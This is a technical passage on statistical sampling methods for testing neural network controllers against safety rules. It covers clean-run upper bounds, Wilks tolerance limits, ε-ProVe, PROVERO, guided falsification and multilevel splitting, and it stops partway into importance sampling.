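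To get independent samples, the tester can run many rollouts with independently drawn starting states and disturbances, and pick one step at random from each. If rollouts take a long time to run, the tester can keep all the steps but treat each rollout as one unit, by computing the share of its steps that are violations and estimating the standard error from how much that share varies between rollouts.

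Dependence alone is unlikely to explain the grid-world result. Even if each episode counted as only one uniform draw, the 25 controllers would have had 12,500 draws in total. If 0.05% of draws were unsafe, the chance that all 12,500 were safe would be about 0.2%. This figure is rough because the researchers kept only controllers that succeeded in at least 95% of episodes, which favours those with few collisions.

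Some controllers also have a memory. The drone's network contains an LSTM layer, which carries information from earlier steps, so the action depends on more than the latest observation. A tester who draws one observation at random also has to choose the contents of the memory, and no real history may produce the contents of a random choice. Replaying a recorded sequence up to the chosen step avoids this problem.

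### Evenly spread samples

Independent uniform draws leave gaps and clumps. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this unevenness by dividing each input's interval into n equal slices and placing n samples so that each slice of each input contains exactly one. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as the Sobol points that SobolBox uses, follow a fixed rule that keeps the share of points in any box close to the box's share of the volume.

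Latin hypercube sampling works best when a violation depends on a single input. Suppose violations fill 1% of the region and the tester draws 100 samples. Independent draws miss the violations 37% of the time, whatever shape they form. If the violations fill exactly one of the 100 slices of one input's range, Latin hypercube sampling always hits them. If they form a square that covers a tenth of each of two inputs and lines up with the slices, it misses them 33% of the time, which is only slightly better than independent draws.

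Latin hypercube sampling does worse than independent sampling when the violations form certain shapes. With two samples and two inputs, it places the points either in the bottom-left and top-right quarters of the region or in the other two quarters. If the violations fill exactly the bottom-left and top-right quarters, it misses them half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two independent draws.

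There is a limit to how much any arrangement of points can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a pocket of violations fills a share p of the region and is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, ignoring edge effects. However the tester places n points, an average of np land in the pocket, so the chance that at least one does is at most np. Reaching 95% detection therefore takes at least 0.95/p points, compared with about 3/p independent draws. For a p of 0.1%, perfect spacing could cut the test from 2,995 samples to 950 at best.

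With many inputs, ordinary sample sizes are too small to achieve even that saving. If a tester divides each of five inputs into ten parts, the region has 100,000 cells. A perfectly spread set of 10,000 samples would occupy 10,000 of them, while the same number of independent draws would occupy about 9,500. With 13 inputs, a grid of 10,000 points has only about two points along each input.

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, discuss several ways to measure how well samples are spread. Star discrepancy measures how evenly the points are distributed, and dispersion measures the size of the largest unexplored areas. Their own measure, cell occupancy, is the logarithm of the number of occupied cells divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells. This score can be high even when most cells are empty.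 For example, it is 0.8 when only 10,000 of 100,000 cells are occupied. They also warn that trying to cover a system's states can waste much of the testing time on states the system can't reach, so they spread the input signals instead.

On a difficult powertrain benchmark, their method found a violation with every random seed, which pseudo-random sampling did not do. The result doesn't isolate the effect of even spacing, because the method also steers its search towards inputs with small margins.

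Peltomäki and Porres (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*. Their search tool started with 75 samples, either uniform or from a Latin hypercube, then used a trained model to choose up to 225 more. They repeated each search 50 times on 14 benchmarks, two of which involve a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. The table gives the falsification rate (the share of searches that found a violation) for these two benchmarks and two others.

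| Benchmark | 300 uniform samples, no guided search | Uniform start, then guided search | Latin hypercube start, then guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet controller, looser tolerance on errors | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Magnet controller, stricter tolerance | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Car speed limit (20 seconds) | 0% | 82% | 70% |
| Distances between five cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the speed-limit benchmark showed a marked difference (p = 0.014), and there the uniform start did better. Neither version ever found a violation on one of the other benchmarks, which leaves 13 informative comparisons. With that many comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in six. These figures mostly reflect the guided search. The five-car benchmark comes closest to testing the samples themselves, because the first 75 were usually enough to find a violation. On that benchmark,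 the Latin hypercube version needed 21 simulations on average and the uniform version 26, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Evenly spread samples also complicate the statistics. The detection formula and Hoeffding's inequality assume independent random draws, so neither applies to a fixed sequence of points. A tester who wants a confidence statement can repeat the test with several independently randomised sets of evenly spread points and compare the results. For most tests of single decisions, drawing more independent samples is simpler.

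### Edges and corners

Uniform draws from a region with many inputs often land near its sides but almost never near its corners. Each input has a 10% chance of falling within 5% of either end of its interval. The probability that all d inputs do is 0.1ᵈ, which is one in 100,000 for five inputs. At least one input is near an end in 41% of draws with five inputs and 75% with 13.

Testing the corners of the region is useful when the margin rises or falls steadily with each input, because its lowest value is then at a corner. For example, the two-input robot's margin never rises as d or g increases, and its lowest value in the region is −1, at the corner d = 0.2, g = 1. Testing all four corners is certain to find that violation, while four uniform draws miss every violation 32% of the time.

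A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners. That is 32 corners for an ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs and 8,192 for the navigation robot with 13, few enough to run in one batch. Running all 131,072 corners for 17 inputs is still practical. With many more inputs, the tester can choose corners at random by setting each input to its lower or upper limit with equal probability.

No published experiments seem to measure how much corner sampling helps with neural network controllers. It can miss every violation, because a network's output need not change steadily across the region and a pocket of violations in the middle contains no corners. Corner tests should therefore supplement uniform draws, and the tester should leave them out of the estimated violation rate. Many corners are also physically odd, with laser readings that jump between zero and maximum from one beam to the next, so a violation there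 may never occur on the real robot.

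## Reporting a run that finds no violation

If a run of n samples finds no violation, the tester can still put an upper bound on the violation rate p, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one violation. The bound depends on n and the confidence the tester wants, and it never reaches zero.

### The bound after a clean run

If the violation rate is p, a run of n independent samples is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let δ be a small probability, such as 5%. For every p above 1 − δ^(1/n), a clean run has a probability below δ. After a clean run, the tester can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

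p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. It comes from solving the detection formula for p instead of n.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on p, 95% confidence | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% | 6.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% | 0.069% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00046% | 0.00069% |

Published upper limits for the same n can differ slightly because some are one-sided and others come from two-sided intervals. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026), which tests random variants of a simulated device, gives a limit of 0.37% after 1,000 clean draws. This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk on the upper side. A report should therefore say whether its limit is one-sided.

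Only samples that could have been violations count towards n. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software for AI agents, measured how often a checker accepted deliberately broken examples. The checker accepted none of 209, and the paper reports a rate of "at most 1.8%" rather than zero. An earlier version gave 1.4% because it counted all 271 examples, including 62 correct ones that could not have produced this error. Someone testing a robot would make the same mistake by counting steps in open space when testing a rule that applies only near obstacles.

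### How much space the bound leaves

If the samples are uniform and all the violations form one cube, the cube spans a fraction p^(1/d) of each input's interval, where d is the number of inputs. The table gives the largest cube consistent, at 95% confidence, with a run that finds no violation.

| Clean samples | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 13 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 31% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17% | 8% | 38% |
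| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0055% | 2% | 22% |

Even if a million random samples reveal no violation, unsafe inputs could still fill a cube that spans 8% of every input's range in an ACAS Xu network and 38% in the navigation robot's network.

Violations with the same total volume could form a cube, a slab that covers the full range of every input except one and 0.0003% of the range of the remaining input, or thousands of separate pockets.

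### Why this is not a 95% chance that the controller is safe

The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated runs. If the true violation rate p is above the stated limit, at most 5% of runs find no violation. The limit also does not establish that p is zero. A controller that breaks its rule on 0.0001% of the region satisfies "p is at most 0.3%", but it is unsafe if the rule allows no exceptions.

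The probability that a particular controller has no violations depends on a prior, which is what the tester believed before the test. Let s be the prior probability that there are no violations, and let M be the chance that an unsafe controller gives a clean run. By Bayes's rule, the probability of safety after a clean run is

s / (s + (1 − s) × M).

Suppose that p is either zero or 0.1%, and that the tester draws 2,995 samples, so M is 5%. If half of all such controllers are safe, a clean run raises the probability that the tested controller is safe to 95%. If a tenth are safe, the probability rises to 69%, and if one in a hundred is safe, it rises to 17%.

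The probability that a controller is safe after a run with no violations also depends on the violation rates of the unsafe controllers. If these rates have the log-uniform spread assumed earlier, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, a run of 10,000 samples finds no violation in 35% of the unsafe controllers. A prior probability of 50% that the controller is safe then rises to 74%.

A tester who wants a neutral prior can treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives almost the same upper limit as before, 1 − δ^(1/(n+1)), and a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next sample is a violation. But the prior assigns zero probability to p = 0, so it can never give a positive probability that the controller is safe. Any positive probability of safety depends heavily on an assumption about what share of controllers are free of violations, which random sampling can't check. Records of similar controllers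 that a formal verifier has examined would be a better basis for that assumption.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

The statistician Samuel Wilks published a more general result in 1942. Applied to controllers, it uses the size of the margins as well as their sign. If the tester draws n inputs and notes the smallest margin, then with confidence α = 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the region has a margin no smaller than that.

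To see why, let t be the margin that exactly a share R of all inputs in the region exceed. The smallest sampled margin is above t only if all n samples come from that share, which happens with probability Rⁿ. Otherwise, the smallest sampled margin is at or below t, so at least a share R of the inputs have larger margins. This argument works for any network, provided the distribution of margins is continuous.

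If the smallest margin is positive, then with confidence α at least a share R of the region obeys the rule. Substituting R = 1 − p and α = 1 − δ recovers the bound for a clean run. In the best-known case, 59 samples cover 95% of the possible values with 95.2% confidence.

Wilks's result also applies to a run with violations. The smallest margin among the five draws from the two-input network was −0.5. Setting R to 0.05^(1/5) lets the tester say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of the region has a margin of −0.5 or more, and the exact share is 93.75%.

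A single outlier can determine the smallest margin, so a tester may prefer the second smallest, which takes 93 samples instead of 59 for the same 95% share and confidence. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that Wilks's limits are often wider than necessary because the tester has to choose one of the sampled values as the limit. With 100 samples, for example, the second smallest gives 96.3% confidence and the third smallest only 88%, so a tester who needs 95% has to use the second smallest.

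Covering many quantities at once takes many samples. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) divides a guarantee of this kind among all the neurons in a network. For 300 neurons, a share of 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, its formula gives about 227 million samples.

Neither form of the bound measures how bad the remaining inputs are. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* notes that such bounds concern how often a threshold is exceeded, not by how much.

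### Mapping safe boxes with ε-ProVe

A clean run produces a single figure for the whole region. With ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues use Wilks's limits to find out which parts of the region are safe. The program works through a list of boxes that at first contains only the input region:

1. Take a box from the list, draw n uniform samples from it and compute their margins.
2. If every margin is zero or more, accept the box as safe.
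3. If every margin is negative, reject the box as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining boxes have reached a minimum size. Leave those undecided boxes out of the safe area.

A quarter of the inputs in the two-input robot's region are violations, so the first set of samples will almost certainly include both safe and unsafe inputs. If the program cuts the region at d = 0.1, it will accept the lower half at once, then keep cutting the upper half along the line between safe and unsafe inputs.

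For ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds and returned 2,462 safe boxes that fill 97.5% of the region. The safe share estimated from a million plain samples was 99.3%. The running time and the number of boxes depend heavily on how the cuts are chosen. The best of five rules cuts where doing so best separates the sampled violations from the safe samples. With a rule that picks an input at random and cuts at the mean of its safe samples, the run took five minutes and produced 31,515 boxes.

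The number of samples per box follows from Wilks's formula. A box in which more than a share 1 − R of the inputs are violations gives n clean samples with probability below Rⁿ. For m boxes with independent samples, the chance of avoiding this error everywhere is at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. To make that at least α, the tester needs

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

With R at 99.5% and α at 99.9%, the number of samples needed per box, n, is about 1,380 for one box and 3,220 for 10,000 boxes. It increases only 2.3 times because the number of boxes, m, appears inside a logarithm. Marzari and colleagues used n = 3,500 in all their experiments.

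Their proof counts only the boxes that the program returns, but every box it samples is a chance to accept a bad one, including those it then splits. They allowed up to 18 splits. If that means 18 splits in succession, the program could sample up to 524,287 boxes. With 3,500 samples per box, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could then reach 1.3% instead of 0.1%. Taking about 4,010 samples per box would bring it back to 0.1%.

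### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem behind ε-ProVe has two parts, one on safety and one on coverage. The safety part guarantees, with confidence α, that violations fill at most a share 1 − R of each accepted box. This guarantee does not depend on the number of inputs.

The coverage guarantee is a lower bound on the fraction of the safe area that the program finds. Let each of the d inputs run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the smallest side a box may have. If the safe area can be made up of boxes with sides of at least kε, the accepted boxes fill at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it.

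This guarantee requires R to be above 1 − ε^d. If all n samples from a box are violations, ε-ProVe rejects the whole box, including any safe cube of side ε inside it. Wilks's limit rules this out only if the cube fills more than a share 1 − R of the box, so the number of samples has to grow in proportion to 1/ε^d. For ε = 0.1, 10,000 boxes and a confidence of 99.9%, each box needs about 1,600 samples with two inputs, 1.6 million with five and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ with 13.

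With R at 99.5% and five inputs, ε must exceed about 0.35. Every interval in the region is then shorter than 3ε, so k is at most 2 and (k − 2)/k is at most zero. At the settings used for ACAS Xu, the guaranteed coverage is therefore zero. The evidence that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe area comes from the experiments, where the shortfall averaged 1.27% but was 5.3% for one navigation controller with 22 inputs.

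A region can also meet the safety guarantee and still contain violations. ACAS Xu network 4.9 has a violation rate of 0.15%, which is below the 0.5% that the guarantee permits (1 − R), so accepting its entire region as one safe box would not break the guarantee. A tester should set 1 − R below the smallest violation rate that matters.

Marzari and colleagues checked the safety guarantee on a small two-input network by running the formal tool ProVe on all 252 accepted boxes. It found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. The paper compares these rates with an expected maximum of 0.05%, but with R at 99.5% the maximum is 0.5%, so both are further below it than the paper suggests. Both boxes are tiny, and their violations fill about five billionths of the region. A single map can't confirm the 99.9% confidence, which describes how often the method fails over many repetitions.

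*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) builds the boxes with a method modelled on random forests, again with a probabilistic guarantee. Li and colleagues also choose boxes from samples but then use the verifier CROWN to prove each one safe or unsafe.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Some testers accept a few violations as long as p is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the tester stops as soon as the 95% upper limit on p falls below it. The tester can stop after 299 samples with no violations, 473 with at most one, 628 with at most two, 773 with at most three or 913 with at most four. If p is exactly 1%, the controller has a 5% chance of passing each of these checks. A tester who makes up to five checks and stops at the first success will pass the controller about 12% of the time, and further checks raise this figure.

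The simplest remedy is to fix n in advance and check the results only once, after all n samples. If the tester wants to check several times, dividing δ among the checks keeps the total risk of error to at most δ. With δ = 5% split equally among five checks, each check would have a 1% chance of error.

The bound for a clean run holds no matter when the tester stops, provided that a single violation ends the test. If p is the true probability of a violation, the bound can be wrong only if the first ln(δ)/ln(1 − p) samples are all clean, which has a probability of at most δ. A tester who runs out of time can therefore report the bound for the samples drawn so far.

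PROVERO, the tool that compares p with a threshold θ, has a valid built-in stopping rule. The user also sets a tolerance η. PROVERO should answer "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, with an error probability of at most δ in each case. If p is between those values, either answer is acceptable.

PROVERO starts with tests that need few samples because they only distinguish rates that are far apart, such as zero and θ. If these are inconclusive, it halves the distance to the threshold and tests again. It calculates the maximum number of tests beforehand and divides δ equally among them. With θ at 10%, η at 0.1% and δ at 1%, it runs at most about 19 tests, and by the published formula it returns "yes" for a controller without violations after about 150 samples.

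*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with the same settings and a true rate of 30%. PROVERO needed 4,246 samples to answer "no", compared with more than 55 million for estimating p to the required precision. This somewhat overstates PROVERO's advantage, since by Hoeffding's inequality about 10.6 million samples would be enough for the estimate. When p is very close to θ, PROVERO needs roughly as many samples as estimation does.

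### Re-using samples after retraining

Engineers usually retrain a controller on the violations they find. If they then test it on the same samples, a clean result is little evidence that violations are rare. Suppose p is 1% and 1,000 samples contain ten violations. Retraining might correct only those ten inputs and their immediate surroundings. The second run would then be clean, and the formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% on p, although p would still be about 1%. With 1,000 fresh samples, the probability of a clean run would be about 0.004%.

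The formula fails because it assumes that the samples are independent of the network. Drawing new samples with a new seed after training is finished fixes this. The threshold also needs to be set independently of the samples, and *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* warns that its limits assume this.

Fresh samples are not quite enough if the engineer repeats the cycle until a controller passes. If 20 successive versions all have a violation rate at the threshold and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the total risk to at most δ, the tester can allow a risk of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third and so on. For a threshold of 0.1% and a total risk of 5%, the first three rounds need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 samples, and each later round needs about 693 more than the one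 before.

Testing several finished networks also requires a correction. In the study just mentioned, the limit after 1,000 clean draws for each of 120 models rises to 0.78% if it has to hold for all the models at once.

Choosing a rule or a region after looking at the samples is another form of re-use. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) handles this with ε-nets, which are sets of samples with at least one sample in every member of a chosen family of sets that has probability at least ε. The number of samples needed depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its members can pick out. For boxes with five inputs, the VC dimension is 10. By Blohm's formula, about 401,000 uniform samples give 95% confidence that, for every box without a sampled violation, the violations inside it make up less than 0.1% of the whole region. The tester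 can therefore choose such boxes after seeing the results. A single rule fixed in advance would need only 2,995 samples.

### Sampling bounds in current tools

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox for bounds of this kind. The user describes the allowed outputs as a set, and SAVER computes each sampled output's signed distance from it, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. If the largest distance is zero or less, the run has found no violation. If it is positive, SAVER reports how far the set has to grow to contain all the samples.

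The toolbox offers two formulas for the sample size n. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution of distances, and halving the permitted error quadruples n. The other formula comes from scenario optimisation, which chooses the best setting that satisfies every sampled case and then bounds the probability that this setting fails on a new case. For a probability of 99.9% at 99.9% confidence, DKW requires 3,800,452 samples and the scenario formula requires 12,510. When the only setting is the size of the set, Wilks's formula also applies and requires 6,905.

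One example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a wing camera. A simple rule steers the aircraft using these estimates. The aircraft starts five metres from the centre line and, despite noise in the images, should be within one metre of it after 100 metres in at least 90% of runs. The DKW formula required 381 simulations, which took two hours. The scenario formula required 126, and Wilks's would require 66.

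The aircraft failed the requirement. The scenario method widened the one-metre limit by 1.25 metres, and DKW widened it by 0.9 metres. But the DKW figure is the 90th percentile of the sampled distances, and the chosen precision was ten percentage points, so the true probability of staying within the DKW limit could be as low as 80%.

Researchers also use these bounds when they design controllers. *SMC-ES* (2026) includes such a check in the automatic design of control policies. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) reports a violation probability of at most 0.01% with 99.9999% confidence. Wilks's formula requires about 138,000 simulated or real experiments for that bound.

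Two papers from November 2026 apply sampling to learned safety certificates, which are networks that mark the states from which a machine can operate safely. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train a certificate that is valid if an inequality holds at every state and time. They draw 200,000 samples, measure how much each one violates the inequality, sort the results from smallest to largest and take the value at rank 198,137, which leaves 1,863 samples above it. If more than 1% of the sampling distribution exceeded that value, about 2,000 or more samples should lie above it, and a count as low as 1,863 would occur at most about once in a thousand runs. They therefore have 99.9% confidence that the violation is no larger than this value on at least 99% of the distribution, and they enlarge the unsafe set accordingly.

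Givens and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a formal certificate, which would require the limit to hold everywhere. Their quadrotor has 13 state variables plus time, so the remaining 1% could be a cube that spans 72% of each variable's range.

Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, learned which starting states let a vehicle join a path safely. Their certificate is a function that should decrease as the vehicle moves, and they approved all states where its value is below a certain level. They fixed the network and the level before drawing a million samples with a new seed. When a sampled state broke the condition, as happened in seven of 12 runs, they lowered the level just enough to exclude it. Because this changes only one number, a scenario bound applies, with the same form as the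 bound for a run with no violations.

That bound applies to states where the function fails to decrease. The share of starting states from which the vehicle fails could be larger, because many paths can pass through a small faulty area. Malik and colleagues therefore simulated another million starting states directly for each of three cases, and found one unsafe approved state in each. With 99.9999% confidence, unsafe approved states fill at most 0.0017% of the whole region. For the quadrotor, approved states make up only about 14% of the region, so up to 0.012% of them could be unsafe. The three unsafe states also show that the earlier million-sample test missed some faults.

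### Wording for a test report

A report of a run that finds no violation should state the upper limit on the probability of a violation and the confidence level, never "p = 0" or "99% safe". It should also name the network version, the rule, the region, the sampling distribution and the planned number of samples. If each sample is a rollout, the limit applies to the probability of a violation per rollout. For the robot rule "do not go forward" and the threshold of 0.05% used earlier, the report could read as follows.

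> We tested version 3.2 of the controller against the rule that it must not choose "forward" when the front distance reading is 0.05 or less. Before the test, we set the number of samples at 9,209, which gives at least a 99% chance of detecting a violation rate of 0.05% or more. After training, we drew the samples independently and uniformly from the 13-input region in the appendix, using a new random seed. We found no violations, so with 99% confidence they fill at most 0.05% of this region. They could still fill a box that spans 56% of each input's interval, so this result does not prove that the controller always obeys the rule. It also does not measure how often the robot will break the rule in operation, where some inputs are much more common than others. Any change to the network, the rule or the region requires a new test with fresh samples.

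## Looking for violations too rare for random sampling

Uniform sampling needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of finding a violation. If p is one in a billion, that is three billion draws, which take 25 minutes at the speed reported for the small ACAS Xu networks. With a simulator that takes ten seconds per rollout, they would take about 950 years. A guided search tries to find a violation in fewer draws by using earlier results to choose where to sample next. The limit of about 1/p samples does not apply to it.

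### How a score guides the search

A random test uses only the sign of the margin, while a guided search also uses its size. Suppose a controller has five inputs between 0 and 1 and breaks its rule only when all five are at least 0.9. The probability p that a uniformly random input breaks the rule is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so random sampling needs 100,000 draws on average to find a violation.

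Now suppose the margin is the total amount by which the inputs fall short of 0.9. The search starts with random values for all five inputs, then redraws them one at a time, in turn, and keeps each new value unless it raises the margin. Each redraw has a 10% chance of landing at 0.9 or above, and an input that gets there stays there. The search takes about 110 network runs on average, because the five inputs don't all have to reach 0.9 in the same draw. With 13 such inputs, it takes about 400 runs, compared with ten trillion random draws.

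The same idea works for rollouts. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the rule that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the car's highest speed in that time. One throttle pattern gives a top speed of 119.6 and a margin of 0.4, while full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a margin of −0.2. A yes-or-no test would give the first pattern the same result as a car that never moved, but a guided search would try small changes to it.

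### Flat and misleading scores

If every safe input has the same score, the scores cannot guide the search towards a violation. In the five-input example, if every safe input scored 1, the search would again need 100,000 draws on average. Scores can also stay constant when only some inputs change. Wherever the two-input robot's "forward" score is zero, its margin is 1 − 5d, which does not depend on the target distance g.

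Rules about a car's gears cause this problem because gears take only whole-number values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested rules requiring the car to stay in a gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The score got stuck at fixed levels such as 0.5, and their search failed in all ten runs for first gear and all ten for fourth.

An engineer can replace a flat score with a handwritten one. The search tool ATheNA does this for the same two rules (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). For first gear, its score rewards throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%, in that order. ATheNA found a violation in five of ten runs for first gear but in none for fourth, where uniform search succeeded three times. The comparison is not quite fair, because a handwritten score includes information that a blind search doesn't use.

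Combining quantities with different units can make a score misleading. Peltomäki and Porres give the example of a rule that is satisfied if the speed stays below 50 or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute. If the speed reaches only 5, the margin is 45. Dividing this by 2,100, the largest margin the engine condition allows, gives 0.02, which makes the input look close to a violation. Dividing it by 50, the largest margin for the speed condition, gives 0.9, which reflects much better how far the input is from a violation.

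Peltomäki and Porres therefore scale each margin by the range of the condition that determines it.

Even with a well-scaled score, a guided search can get stuck at an input where the margin is low but positive and every small change raises it. Restarting from new random inputs helps, as does drawing some of the samples uniformly from the region. If the search finds no violation, only the uniform samples support the bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, because the guided samples are not independent draws from the region.

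### A property-directed search on ACAS Xu

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, describe a guided search that needs no access to the network's weights. It turns the safety property into the task of making one output as large or as small as possible. For the second ACAS Xu property, for example, the search tries to raise the score of "clear of conflict". It then works as follows:

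1. Draw 150 inputs uniformly from the region, 30 for each of the network's five inputs.
2. Run the network on them and stop if one is a violation.
3. Rank the samples by the chosen output and call the best few "positive" and the rest "negative".
4. Pick one of the five inputs and one positive sample at random. Narrow that input's interval around the positive sample so as to cut off the negative ones.
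5. Draw 150 new samples from the smaller box and repeat, always keeping the best sample so far.
6. If every interval becomes narrower than 0.000001, start again with a new random seed. Give up after 60 seconds.

Their worked example has two inputs, x₁ from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 1 to 5, and an output that must stay below 15. The first three samples are (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), with outputs of 8, 14 and 13. The highest output comes from (6, 4), so the search narrows x₁ to values near 6. It then draws (6, 5), whose output of 16 violates the limit.

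Step 4 as printed needs a correction because it resets the interval's end for each negative sample, so a sample far from the positive one can move the end outwards again. An implementation should move the end only when this shrinks the interval.

Das and Mohalik ran the search 100 times on each pair of network and property. Their results table lists 43 pairs for which more than 90 runs succeeded, and all 100 succeeded on 42 of them. (The text gives 43 as the number of networks that break the second property, but the table has 36 for that property and seven for others.) The search was slower than the verifier nnenum on two pairs and the verifier Neurify on two others. On network 2.9, the search took half a second, compared with six seconds for Neurify and 50 for nnenum.

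The results lack a comparison with uniform sampling. In 25 of the 43 pairs, the search needed an average of 150 samples or fewer, which is no more than it draws in its first round, when it samples uniformly. In six of these pairs, the first sample was a violation every time. For four networks, the average number of uniform draws needed to find a violation can be calculated as 1/p, where p is the violation rate given earlier.

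| Network | Violation rate | Uniform draws, on average | Guided search, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.15% | about 670 | 2,650 |
| 2.1 | about 0.7% | about 140 | 318 |
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 70 | 122 |
| 5.8 | 2.2% | 45 | 48 |

Guidance did not help on any of the four, and on network 4.9 it quadrupled the number of samples. The first three figures are consistent with a search that succeeds only in the uniform round of each attempt and wastes the next 300 to 500 samples before restarting. This is probably because the search scores samples by the "clear of conflict" output alone, while a violation requires that output to be higher than the other four. The search may therefore zoom in on an area where another output is higher still. A better score would be the margin between "clear of conflict" and the highest of the other outputs.

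The search may do better than uniform sampling on the hardest pairs, such as the one with network 1.6, where it took almost 70,000 samples and 19 seconds on average. Confirming this would require a uniform run on the same network. At the batch speed reported for ACAS Xu, on different hardware, uniform sampling could draw 38 million samples in 19 seconds.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It can estimate the violation rate, p, as well as find violations. If p is one in a million, the series could have six steps with a probability of 0.1 each, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

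1. Draw 10,000 inputs uniformly and sort them by margin.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the first level, and about a tenth of the region lies below it.
3. Copy the 1,000 inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy many times by a small random amount. Undo any move that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level. The copies gradually spread out over the part of the region below the level.
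5. Find the tenth of these inputs with the smallest margins, which gives the next level, and repeat.
6. When a level would fall below zero, set it to zero and count the share of inputs that are violations. Multiply the shares from all the steps.

If the copies spread out perfectly, each step contributes a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.0009. The total over six steps is 0.0054, which gives a relative standard error of 7.3%. Plain sampling would need 185 million draws for the same accuracy.

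The moves in step 4 also require network runs. The next table assumes 1,000 moves per copy, as in the main experiment of *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018).

| Violation rate | Steps | Network runs with splitting | Plain samples for the same accuracy | Plain samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 20 million | 370,000 | 3,000 |
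| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 50 million | 185 million | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 80 million | 120 billion | 3 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 110 million | 93 trillion | 3 trillion |

Making violations ten times rarer adds one step to splitting but multiplies the work of plain sampling by ten. At a rate of 10⁻³, splitting takes far more work than plain sampling. At 10⁻⁶, it takes somewhat less if the tester wants to estimate the rate, but plain sampling still takes less work to find a single violation.

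Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the network's 500 properties, 172 have violations. Plain sampling missed the violations in eight of these, even with ten billion samples per property. Splitting found violations in all 172 and none in the other 328. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on image classifiers with far more inputs, wherever violations were common enough to compare the two methods. The classifier with about 3,000 inputs needed more moves per copy than the one with about 800.

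If a network has no violations, the levels keep falling but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. This result does not prove that there are no violations, because splitting searches by following low margins and can miss a small pocket of violations surrounded by inputs with high margins. The first 10,000 draws will probably all miss the pocket, and the copies then move towards other parts of the region.

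Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2020 for testing self-driving systems, develops this idea. It replaces the fixed levels with a series of distributions that gradually shift towards low margins, and uses the gradient of the margin to move the samples. A trained network reshapes the space so that the samples move through it more easily.

### Importance sampling

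Importance sampling draws more often from places where the tester expects violations and then corrects for this. Let f(x) be the original density of an input x, and q(x) the density that the tester samples from instead. Each violation found counts as f(x)/q(x) rather than 1:

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of f(x)/q(x) over all violations found.

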